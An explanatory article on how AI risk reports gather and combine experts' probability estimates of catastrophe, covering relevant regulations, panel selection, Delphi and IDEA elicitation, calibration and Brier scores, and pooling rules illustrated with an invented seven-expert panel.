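# Combining Experts' Risk Probabilities in AI Risk Reports: Pooled Estimates, Committees and Signed Dissents

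## What AI risk reports are and where their probabilities come from

An AI risk report gathers the evidence on the catastrophic risk from an AI developer's systems and assesses how large that risk is. The developer or an outside group may write it. A catastrophic risk is one of harm on the scale of mass deaths or billions in damage, and the reports usually consider help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over a model. The writers may state the risk as a number or as a word such as "moderate". Both depend on someone's judgment, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count from. When several people judge the same risk, they often disagree, sometimes by factors of a thousand, and the writers have to decide how to handle the disagreement.

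### Risk reports and safety cases

*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, a blog post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, proposes in detail what a risk report should contain. A report would cover whether the company kept its own safety commitments, what incidents occurred, what employees think about current and future risk, and where the evidence is too thin to rule a danger out. It should give readers all the significant non-public information that bears on the size of the risk, but it would not need to make a specific claim about the level of risk.

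*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk". A typical one argues from inability, for example that the model cannot give much help to someone building a weapon because it failed every test of weapons knowledge. The conclusion is fixed from the outset, and the rest of the safety case supports it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety cases do not aim to estimate the likelihood or severity of harm. A risk report, by contrast, can put the chance of disaster at 3% and leave others to debate whether that is acceptable.

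Redwood Research prefers risk reports to safety cases mainly because of how the task affects the people doing it. Researchers who must argue that a model is safe will look for reasons that it is, under pressure to make the company look good, and the company probably would not stop if the argument failed. The post also considers the objection that developers should bear the burden of proof, and that when evidence is sparse, it matters politically whether the public hears "they cannot show it is safe" or "there is no compelling evidence of danger". Redwood Research accepts that developers bear this burden but expects that insisting on safety cases would, in practice, produce bad ones. It would include the safety case in the risk report, where others can criticise it. Apart from the politics, framing matters to anyone collecting probabilities, because a person assigned to show that a model is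 safe is badly placed to estimate how likely it is to be unsafe.

Developers are the obvious choice to write risk reports because they hold most of the evidence. Anthropic has published risk reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed. In a post, Redwood Research says it would like publicly named outsiders without a financial stake to review such reports, comment on the level of risk and the company's redactions, and ideally write the whole report from inside the company. Part of its case is that critics can more easily fault a company for shutting out a particular reviewer than for how it staffs an internal team whose members are unknown to outsiders. Redwood does not assume that outsiders are obviously better judges than employees, at least at companies with strong safety teams.

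International panels work on a broader question, the risks of general-purpose AI as a whole. The best-known example, the *International AI Safety Report*, drew on more than 100 experts for its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They included an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, which gave only technical feedback. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for the text, but the disclaimer says it does not necessarily represent his views or those of any individual contributor. The report names nearly everyone involved but does not give their personal estimates.

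### What laws and company policies ask for in late 2026

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a class that the Act presumes to begin at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's powers to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. A company that signs the Code must send the EU's AI Office a "Model Report" before it puts such a model on the market. The Code, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires the provider to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and to name the conditions under which that justification would fail. This part of the report is effectively a safety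 case. The provider must also supply its risk estimates, its evaluation results and any available reports from outside evaluators, which are the usual contents of a risk report. The public gets at most a summary of the Model Report.

Three American states have passed AI safety laws. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Large developers must publish a "transparency report" with each new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risk from their own internal use of the models, by default every three months (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act was finalised on 27 March 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027 (Davis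 Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the transparency reports it requires as identical to California's. Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

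Unlike the other two laws, the Illinois law requires an independent third party to audit each large developer every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this the law's most significant departure from the other two. The bill as the state Senate passed it, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the lead auditor to sign the result.

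None of these rules requires anyone to publish a numerical probability, or requires a developer to name the people whose judgement informed its risk assessment.

| Rule | Must the developer give a number? | Must it name the assessors? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No. It must estimate probability, but "unlikely" will do | Not the individuals. It attaches outside evaluators' reports where available and explains its choice of evaluator |
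| California SB 53 | No. It summarises its assessments and their results | No. It states the extent of third-party involvement |
| New York RAISE Act | No, as in California | No, as in California |
| Illinois Act | No, in the reporting section of the Senate-passed text | Only the auditors, who check compliance and do not estimate risk |

The EU Code comes closest to requiring a number. Signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm", and the sample formats are a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros, a score such as "critical", and a grid entry such as "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". When companies forecast how soon they will reach the next tier of dangerous capability, they may use probability distributions and draw on aggregate forecasts made with other providers. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful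 manipulation* reports that the Commission's taskforce of signatories has discussed combining the companies' estimates into one industry view. The Code also lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the uncertainties to allow for when a company sets its safety margin, but gives no method for measuring it.

The American definitions are precise about severity but vague about probability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Readers must decide for themselves whether a chance of one in a thousand per year is "material".

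Companies' own policies do little to fill the gap. These policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, describe how a developer identifies and limits catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. One criterion was whether the company states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on this criterion, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The researchers scored published commitments, so a company's private practices may be better than its score suggests. Several of the largest developers have since published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still finds that they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely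 independent audits.

A developer that publishes a probability with names attached therefore chooses to do so, and people disagree about whether it should. California law prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A written record of how the company reached its estimate would presumably help show that the statement was reasonable.

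### Why there are no frequencies to report

An aviation regulator can estimate risk by dividing accidents by flights, but there is almost no such data for catastrophic harm from AI. Touzet and colleagues list this lack of historical data first among the sources of uncertainty. They also list outsiders' poor access to the models and the way developers make them, using an optimisation procedure that fits billions of numbers to data and leaves engineers without a blueprint of the result. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries grew safer by learning from accidents, an approach that works poorly when the first accident could be irreversible or global.

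A few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were 63% a year, three years would still pass without one about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a 1% yearly chance with the same confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. The systems would also have to stay the same throughout, but developers replace them every few months.

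Laboratory tests help, but Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. To get from a score to a probability of harm, someone has to set out a scenario and estimate the probability of each step. In an invented example, an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a group attempts a biological attack with a model's help this year, a 20% chance that the model then gives decisive help despite its safeguards, and a 5% chance that such an attempt causes mass casualties. Multiplied together, these give 0.1%. A colleague who accepts the first two figures but puts the last at 50% arrives at 1%. Testing the model mostly helps to estimate the second figure. The multiplication is valid only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Touzet and colleagues say that published attempts at quantification tend to overlook such dependencies.

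The two experts have produced subjective probabilities. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses one person's degree of belief that an event will happen. Two people can look at the same evidence, make no mistake in arithmetic, and hold different subjective probabilities. Some of these numbers can still be judged better than others, because people who state many of them build up a record that others can check.

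### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events and one happens, her forecasts match the outcomes exactly. Ten is a small sample, though. A forecaster whose 10% forecasts are perfectly calibrated in the long run will see none of ten events happen about 35% of the time, and two or more about 26% of the time. She will see four or more only about 1 time in 80, so that result would be hard to put down to bad luck.

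Good calibration does not require much knowledge. Someone who knows only that one in ten events of a certain kind happens can say 10% every time and be perfectly calibrated without any idea which one it will be. The Brier score also measures how well a forecaster distinguishes events that happen from those that don't. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Over ten events of which one happens, a forecaster who always says 10% averages 0.09, while one who gives 60% to the event that happens and 5% to each of the others averages about 0.018.

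Forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 20% has an expected score of 0.16 if she reports 20%, and a worse 0.17 if she reports 10% to reassure her employer or 30% to alarm the public.

Forecasts of rare catastrophes usually receive almost the same score, even when they差 differ greatly. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. The two forecasters disagree about the risk by a factor of ten, but their scores are too close to show which of them to believe. Evidence about their judgement has to come mostly from other questions.

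### An example panel

A panel is the group of people whose probability judgements a report collects. Suppose a developer asks seven experts how likely it is that one of its models will cause a catastrophe within the next year, and they answer:

0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%.

The experts are invented, and the worked examples throughout use their numbers. The highest answer is 4,000 times the lowest.

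Whoever writes the report has to combine these numbers to give readers a single figure to act on, and the result depends heavily on the method. The median of the seven answers is 1%, while the mean is 7.7%, which is higher than five of them. A company that had promised to accept a risk of no more than 2% would be within its limit if the report used the median, but over it if the report used the mean.

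The writer must also show the spread, because a panel of seven people who all said 1% would have the same median but be in a very different state of knowledge. The writer must also record who holds which view and why. From the seven numbers alone, a reader cannot tell whether the expert at 40% or the one at 0.01% has seen a test result that the others have not, understood the question differently, or is wrong.

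## Choosing the panel, wording the question and collecting independent estimates

The developer asked the example panel about "a catastrophe" within the next year without saying what would count as one. One expert may have pictured a million deaths and another a billion-dollar cyberattack. They might disagree less if they all had the same event in mind, so the developer should settle the wording before approaching any experts.

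### Wording the question

A precise question fixes the event, its minimum severity, the period and the conditions. It also makes clear whether the experts should estimate the total risk or only the risk that the model adds. The developer might rewrite its question like this:

> What is the probability that, during 2027, at least one incident (a) kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, and (b) would not have reached that scale if the company had never built Model M? Assume that the company offers M to the public throughout the year with the safeguards in Annex A running, and does not publish the model for download. Include misuse, accidents, harm from stolen copies and anything M does without instructions.

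The thresholds resemble those in the American state laws. Part (b) will be hard to judge after an incident, so the developer should also name who will decide whether the incident counts. If the seven experts answer this version and their numbers don't change, they disagree about the risk itself.

A severity threshold is harder to write when it covers several kinds of harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts and defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. They concede that these may not be equally bad, since permanent authoritarian rule might be as bad as 100 million deaths. After a trial in which six experts thought aloud as they answered, they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because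 some AI risks already cost more than that each year. But the "severe" category still stopped at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion was too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". Asking experts to think aloud is an easy way to find faults in a question, but someone also has to check the corrections.

The period a probability covers matters because a 10% chance over five years is only about 2.1% a year if the risk stays constant. If another panel estimates about 2.1% a year, the two panels agree, but a reader who doesn't convert the figures will think they differ nearly fivefold.

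A developer can state the conditions for a risk estimate more easily than a general survey can. Saeri and colleagues asked for one set of estimates on the assumption that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. They kept the description short because a figure such as a share of GDP would have meant little even to specialists, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. A developer can list the safeguards it runs. It can also ask each expert for a second estimate that assumes the safeguards are removed, and compare the two to see how much of the claimed safety depends on them.

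Experts can easily confuse total and added risk. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a large incident next year at 1.5% with the model on the market and 1.2% without it. She could honestly answer 1.5% or 0.3%, depending on what she thinks the developer is asking. The rewritten question covers harm that the model causes, with no deduction for attacks that it helps defenders stop. A developer interested in the net effect should ask for both probabilities and subtract the second from the first.

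Added risk also depends on what a model is compared with. If five companies sell equally capable models, each can truthfully report that its own adds almost nothing, because attackers could use the other four, even though the five together have raised the total risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing attackers who use AI with attackers who make little or no use of it. The paper describes the method of SaferAI, a research organisation that builds numerical models of AI risk, mostly for cyberattacks. The paper notes that the comparison works differently for loss of control, because that risk would not exist without AI.

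SaferAI splits an attack scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage, and asks its experts about each separately rather than about the overall risk. It also specifies how capable the AI is by naming the hardest task it can solve from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. The model solves that task more than nine times out of ten and mostly fails at anything harder. An expert might have to estimate how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware with such a model. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, so that SaferAI can later get an estimate for a new model from its test results.

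Murray and colleagues see advantages and disadvantages in narrow questions. An expert can reason about one step more easily than about a whole attack, and the answers show where the risk comes from. But an expert who judges the whole attack can allow for routes that the modeller forgot. Experts who judge separate steps may also picture different attacks, in which case the product of their answers describes no attack that could happen. A risk report could reasonably ask each expert for the probability of each step and of the whole attack. If an expert's step probabilities multiply to 0.1% but her overall answer is 2%, her explanation of the difference may be more useful than either number.

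### Choosing the experts

A question about AI-assisted biological weapons calls for expertise in both pathogens and language models. Few people have both, and Murray and colleagues expect the shortage to be worse in biology than in cybersecurity, which is closer to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts considered who should supply the estimates. Participants thought that meaningful answers require people with deep knowledge of both the field and AI, who are very scarce. They discussed superforecasters, generalists with outstanding forecasting records, as a partial substitute. Some superforecasters can compete with specialists on certain questions, but it is unclear whether they can judge how much a model helps with one technical step of a cyberattack.

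The choice of panelists also affects how high the estimates are. Saeri and colleagues, who chose specialists, cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. They acknowledge that forecasters might have been better calibrated. A report with room for both groups can print their figures separately, so that readers see how much the estimates depend on who was asked.

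Relying on volunteers adds another bias, because people who answer a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than those who ignore the invitation. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, found through their own database and colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. They recruited others through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. All participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. In the final sample, 79% came from Europe or North America.

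A single invitation can change a small panel's result. Without the expert who gave 40%, the example panel's mean falls from 7.7% to 2.3% and its median from 1% to 0.75%. An organiser who knows roughly what people think can therefore determine the result by deciding whom to invite, perhaps without meaning to. Organisers can reduce this risk by writing down, before the first invitation, which kinds of expertise and schools of thought the panel needs, and by publishing that list with the number of people who declined.

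### Who appoints the panel and who pays for it

The United Nations has recently had to defend the independence of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which its members approved in February 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres promised that the panel would supply "rigorous, independent scientific insight" (Euronews, 2026). The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists 40 people from all five UN regions, with backgrounds that include universities, companies, civil society and government. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, leads the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

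The UN Secretary-General draws up a shortlist for the panel, and the member states appoint its members. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, pointed out in July that the panel's independence therefore has to be secured from both states and industry. The panel's first report named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors, but it did not give the amounts or conditions of their donations or include declarations of the members' own interests. Tucker and colleagues said this was not evidence of capture, but they did not think the public should have to take the panel's independence on trust.

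On 25 September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in the British outlet Byline Times that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies it has assessed. The article's headline was *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. A shared donor is a weaker tie than a salary or shares, and it does not show that any member made a biased judgement. Still, itemised declarations of interest in the first report would have let readers weigh the ties without a newspaper having to find them.

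Part of the trouble began when the panel was founded. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution without specifying how the panel would get its rules of procedure. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Anyone setting up a panel for a risk report can avoid the same problem by agreeing on the rules before choosing the members.

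Excluding everyone with industry ties would exclude many of the people who have worked with unreleased models. The United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific panels draw on private-sector knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest, which is hard to do. Under the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, the main expert committee would have no members with direct ties to industry or government, but each working group could include up to three specialists with industry ties.

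A developer that picks the panel for a report on its own models has a direct conflict of interest. It could let an outside body make the final choice, and publish each member's employers, shareholdings and grants. It could also report the result with and without the members who have a stake, so that readers can judge the difference. If the example panel's experts who gave 0.01% and 0.1% held shares in the developer, excluding them would raise the median from 1% to 2%.

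This check requires the organiser to know who gave which number and to be willing to say so. Saeri and colleagues instead kept answers anonymous and aggregated them, arguing that this limits the influence of any one person's interests, since some of their experts may hold posts in organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. That is fair for a panel of 272, but each member of a panel of seven has far more influence on the result, and anonymity would hide what a sceptical reader wants to check.

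### Why experts should answer before they talk

Averaging helps because one person's error partly cancels another's, and it helps less when people make the same errors. Suppose each of n experts has an error with variance s² (the average squared size of the error, if errors average zero), and any two experts' errors have correlation r. The average of their judgements then has variance

s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

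The formula comes from adding up every pairing of experts. Each of the n experts paired with herself contributes s², each of the n(n − 1) pairings of different experts contributes rs², and dividing the sum by n² gives the variance of the average. When r is 0, this variance is s²/n, as it is for n independent experts. When r is 0.5, the average of ten experts has a variance of 0.55s², the same as 1.8 independent experts. The term (1 − r)/n shrinks as the panel grows, but r stays the same, so at a correlation of 0.5 no panel can reduce the variance further than two independent experts would.

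| Size of panel | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

*Number of independent experts that would give an equally accurate average.*

Five experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 therefore produce a better pooled estimate than a hundred whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. An organiser with a limited budget should usually look for people who think differently rather than add more people from the same research group. The formula assumes that all experts are equally accurate and all pairs equally correlated, which is never quite true. Nobody can measure this correlation for forecasts of catastrophes, since that would require knowing the right answers. The formula is therefore useful for deciding how to build a panel, but not for calculating a margin of error for a published estimate.

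Experts' errors are correlated because they read the same papers, see the same test results, work for the same few employers and listen to each other. If a famous professor opens the meeting with "well under 1%", the others will hesitate to say 20%. An organiser can remove almost all of this influence by having each expert submit a written estimate, with reasons, before any discussion.

Giving every expert the same briefing makes them all better informed, but it also exposes them all to any misleading test result it contains. If a briefing halved each expert's error variance, s², but raised the correlation between their errors, r, from 0.2 to 0.5, the error variance of a ten-person panel's average would barely change, going from 0.28s² to 0.275s². Background documents are still worth sending, but organisers should include evidence that points in different directions and leave out their own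 estimates.

Murray and colleagues ran a small test of what happens when an expert sees someone else's numbers first. They sent a cybersecurity reviewer twelve estimated probabilities with reasons, three of which they had falsified. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and a slightly low number is harder to catch than a falsified one.

### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

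Elicitation is the general name for structured procedures that get probability judgements from experts. The best-known one, the Delphi method, keeps the experts apart and lets them exchange arguments anonymously:

1. The organiser sends every expert the same question and background material.
2. Each expert privately returns an estimate with reasons.
3. The organiser sends everyone the spread of estimates and the reasons, without names.
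4. Each expert revises the estimate or keeps it, again with reasons.
5. The organiser repeats the last two steps for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers stop moving.

Saeri and colleagues give two reasons for using it. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform or defer to status, and seeing each other's reasons lets experts correct misunderstandings of the question. But an expert who sees that her estimate is far from the others may also move towards them without having learned anything. The organiser should keep the estimates from every round, because a spread that narrows after experts read a new argument is better evidence of learning than one that narrows after they see only a chart of the group's estimates.

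The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi process in which the experts talk to each other between two private rounds. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. As SaferAI uses it, it works like this:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the background material and makes a first estimate alone.
2. Discuss: the experts compare their first estimates and reasons, while superforecasters question the reasoning.
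3. Estimate: each expert makes a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. Aggregate: the organiser combines the second estimates.

Each estimate has four parts: a best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between those two extremes. An expert might say that one step of an attack succeeds 30% of the time, with a plausible range of 10% to 60%, and that she is 80% sure of that range. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people who have to name the extremes must think about how they could be wrong. The confidence figure also makes ranges comparable, because two experts can give the same range when one is 50% sure of it and the other is 95% sure.

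SaferAI first gives its experts advice on forecasting and some simple calibration exercises. The same group then answers every question about a scenario, in two rounds spread over a longer period to avoid fatigue. Finally, SaferAI's computer simulation picks one expert at random for each run and uses all of that expert's answers, so that a pessimist's estimate for one step stays with the same person's estimate for the next. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges describe uncertainty about average values and probably understate the risk where rare, enormous losses dominate.

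Delphi is easier to run with hundreds of people in many countries. IDEA suits a panel of seven or ten with a technical question, because the experts talk to each other and can ask someone who estimated 40% what evidence she has seen. Forceful speakers can also sway the second round of estimates, and the private first estimates are then the only record of what people thought before the discussion.

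### The 2025 survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues' study, led by researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland, is a large Delphi exercise on AI risk. Its experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons, but experts estimated the severity only of those they said they knew about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

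For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this twice, once assuming no additional measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and once assuming sensible and affordable ones ("pragmatic mitigations").

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
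| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These are averages across the experts. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With mitigations, five stayed above 10% (three of those in the table, plus environmental harm and inequality), and none fell below 5%.

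The figures are high partly because the definition of catastrophe is broad. A $100 billion loss counts even if nobody dies, so the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is not a 21% chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They also report that experts disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level, the estimate a risk report needs, and that three rounds of anonymous exchange did not settle the disagreement.

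The 24 figures can't be combined into one without knowing how the risks are related. Adding them gives an impossible total, because the 18 risks at 10% or more come to at least 180%. The categories also overlap. If someone uses AI to make a biological weapon, that belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The risks also share causes, such as a race between companies that makes everyone careless. With 18 risks at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they all came down to the same disaster.

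The survey had no question about the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, and nobody can calculate that chance from the separate answers. In MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining the figures for these reasons. Different people also rated different risks, so the 24 averages do not describe the beliefs of any one group. If a risk report needs an overall probability, its writers have to ask every panel member for it directly.

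### Simulating experts with language models

SaferAI's procedure takes each expert up to a month of part-time work per scenario, so Murray and colleagues also tried simulating the experts with a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote profiles of imaginary cybersecurity specialists, such as a "red team operator" who attacks companies' systems to test them. For each question, the estimating model first analyses the skills the benchmark task requires. It then takes on a profile, sets a plausible range, checks for over- and underconfidence, and gives an estimate with reasons. SaferAI averages the answers from five profiles.

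The checks gave mixed support. The simulated experts could tell hard hacking exercises from easy ones, gave higher estimates for more capable AI, and responded sensibly when the researchers made the attackers or the defenders stronger. Their answers closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts. When SaferAI described the same AI models through two different benchmarks, the estimates of how much the models helped attackers differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This consistency is necessary but doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since a program that answered 20% to every question would also be consistent.

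Participants at the 2026 workshop had doubts about using language models' estimates, but many wanted to see the idea tested because human experts are so scarce. Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, acknowledge the problems. Nobody has shown that the estimates are accurate in absolute terms, and because the human groups disagree with each other, matching one of them is weak evidence of accuracy. The answers reflect the training data, and other researchers have found that models favour well-documented situations and contradict one another. Asking language models how dangerous language models are is also circular. Finally, policymakers may not accept a machine's estimate even if it is as good as a person's.

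Another reason for caution is that five profiles played by one model share all of its training data and most of its mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the five would be worth 1.1 independent experts under the correlation formula, and fifty would be worth hardly more. Jackson and colleagues favour hybrid approaches in which people oversee the model's estimates. A risk report that uses simulated experts should not count them as panel members and should print their figures separately. They could be most useful before the real panel meets, when an organiser can test a draft question on them many times to find wording that allows two readings.

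## Combining several probabilities into one

Four common rules for combining the example panel's seven answers give results from 0.95% to 7.7%, an eightfold range. An organiser who chooses a rule after seeing the answers can therefore choose the result, so organisers should commit to a rule in writing before the first answer arrives.

### Four rules applied to the example panel

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the n probabilities divided by n. The panel's seven answers add up to 53.61%, so their mean is 7.7%. Statisticians call this rule the linear pool and use the same name when they give some experts more weight than others.

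The median is the middle answer, 1%, or the average of the two middle answers if the panel has an even number of members.

For a trimmed mean, the organiser drops equal numbers of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. Dropping 0.01% and 40% leaves an average of 2.7%. Dropping 0.1% and 10% as well lowers the average to 1.2%.

The geometric mean of odds takes three steps:

1. Convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). An answer of 40% becomes 0.667, and an answer of 1% becomes 0.0101.
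2. Multiply the n odds together and take the nth root. For the panel this gives 0.00963, or odds of about 1 to 104.
3. Convert the result, o, back into a probability, o/(1 + o). For the panel this is 0.95%.

Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so statisticians also call this rule the logarithmic pool. The conversion to odds is necessary because geometric means of the probabilities themselves may not add up to 100%. For the panel's seven estimates, the geometric mean is 0.88% for catastrophe and 91.1% for no catastrophe, a total of only 92%. Scaling both up until they add to 100% gives a 0.95% probability of catastrophe again.

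The rules respond very differently when a single expert leaves or changes her mind:

| Rule | All seven | Without the 40% expert | Without the 0.01% expert | 0.01% becomes one in a billion | 40% becomes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.7% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 7.7% | 13.4% |
| Trimmed mean (one from each end) | 2.7% | 0.9% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Median | 1% | 0.75% | 1.5% | 1% | 1% |
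| Geometric mean of odds | 0.95% | 0.47% | 2.0% | 0.19% | 1.2% |

The 40% answer accounts for three quarters of the arithmetic mean, and the 40% and 10% answers together account for 93% of it. If the other five experts all answered 0%, the mean would still be 7.1%. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to very low answers. If the most optimistic expert moves from one in ten thousand to one in a billion, the pooled estimate falls fivefold, although hardly anyone can tell such small probabilities apart by judgement. If that expert answers 0%, the pooled estimate is 0% whatever the others think.

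Neither change affects the median or the trimmed mean. This is useful if the extreme answers are careless, but harmful if the expert at 40% is the only one who has seen an alarming test result.

### Why averaging calibrated forecasts spoils their calibration

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, describe linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of the forecasts, as by far the most popular method. They also proved that if two or more calibrated forecasters give different forecasts, any weighted average that gives weight to more than one of them is not calibrated.

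The average of perfectly calibrated forecasts can be underconfident, meaning that it stays too close to the base rate. In an extreme case, one forecaster knows only that one event in ten happens and always says 10%, while another knows the future and always says 0% or 100%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average is 5% for events that don't happen and 55% for events that do.

The general proof for two forecasters is short. Let p and q be their probabilities over many questions, y the outcome (1 or 0), and m = (p + q)/2 their average. Calibration means that outcomes average p whenever the first forecaster says p, so the covariance of p with y equals the variance of p. The same holds for q. It follows that

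Cov(m, y) = ½(Var p + Var q), while Var m = ½(Var p + Var q) − ¼Var(p − q).

If m, the average of two calibrated forecasts p and q, were itself calibrated, its covariance with the outcome would equal its variance, which requires p − q to be constant. Calibrated forecasts both average to the base rate, so that constant is zero and the forecasts are identical. Whenever they differ, outcomes move more than one for one with m, so m is underconfident.

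*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) reports that Hora's *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities* (2004) had earlier proved a similar result for forecasts of quantities such as costs. According to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), the underconfidence equals twice the expected disagreement between the forecasts.

Disagreement also increases the benefit of averaging. The Brier score of the arithmetic mean equals the experts' average Brier score minus the average squared distance of their answers from the mean. For the example panel, the subtracted term is 0.018. If no catastrophe happens, the experts' average score is 0.024 and the mean's is 0.006. If one does happen, the experts' average is 0.871 and the mean's score is 0.853. In either case, the mean beats a randomly picked expert by 0.018 on average, though it may still be badly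 calibrated.

The calibration theorem assumes that each expert is calibrated, and nobody has shown this for experts on AI catastrophes. If they are overconfident, averaging their probabilities can improve calibration. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that Hora also found this. Suppose two experts always answer 2% or 98% about events that happen half the time, and each is on the right side only 80% of the time, independently of the other. When they agree, their average gives 98% to the side they chose, and they are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, their average is 50%, and the event happens half the time. The average is therefore much better calibrated than either expert.

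Statisticians have several ways to correct an underconfident mean. One is to trim the extreme forecasts before averaging. Ranjan and Gneiting instead pass the average through a curve whose shape they fit to past forecasts and outcomes. The curve can't be fitted this way for AI catastrophes because there are no past outcomes.

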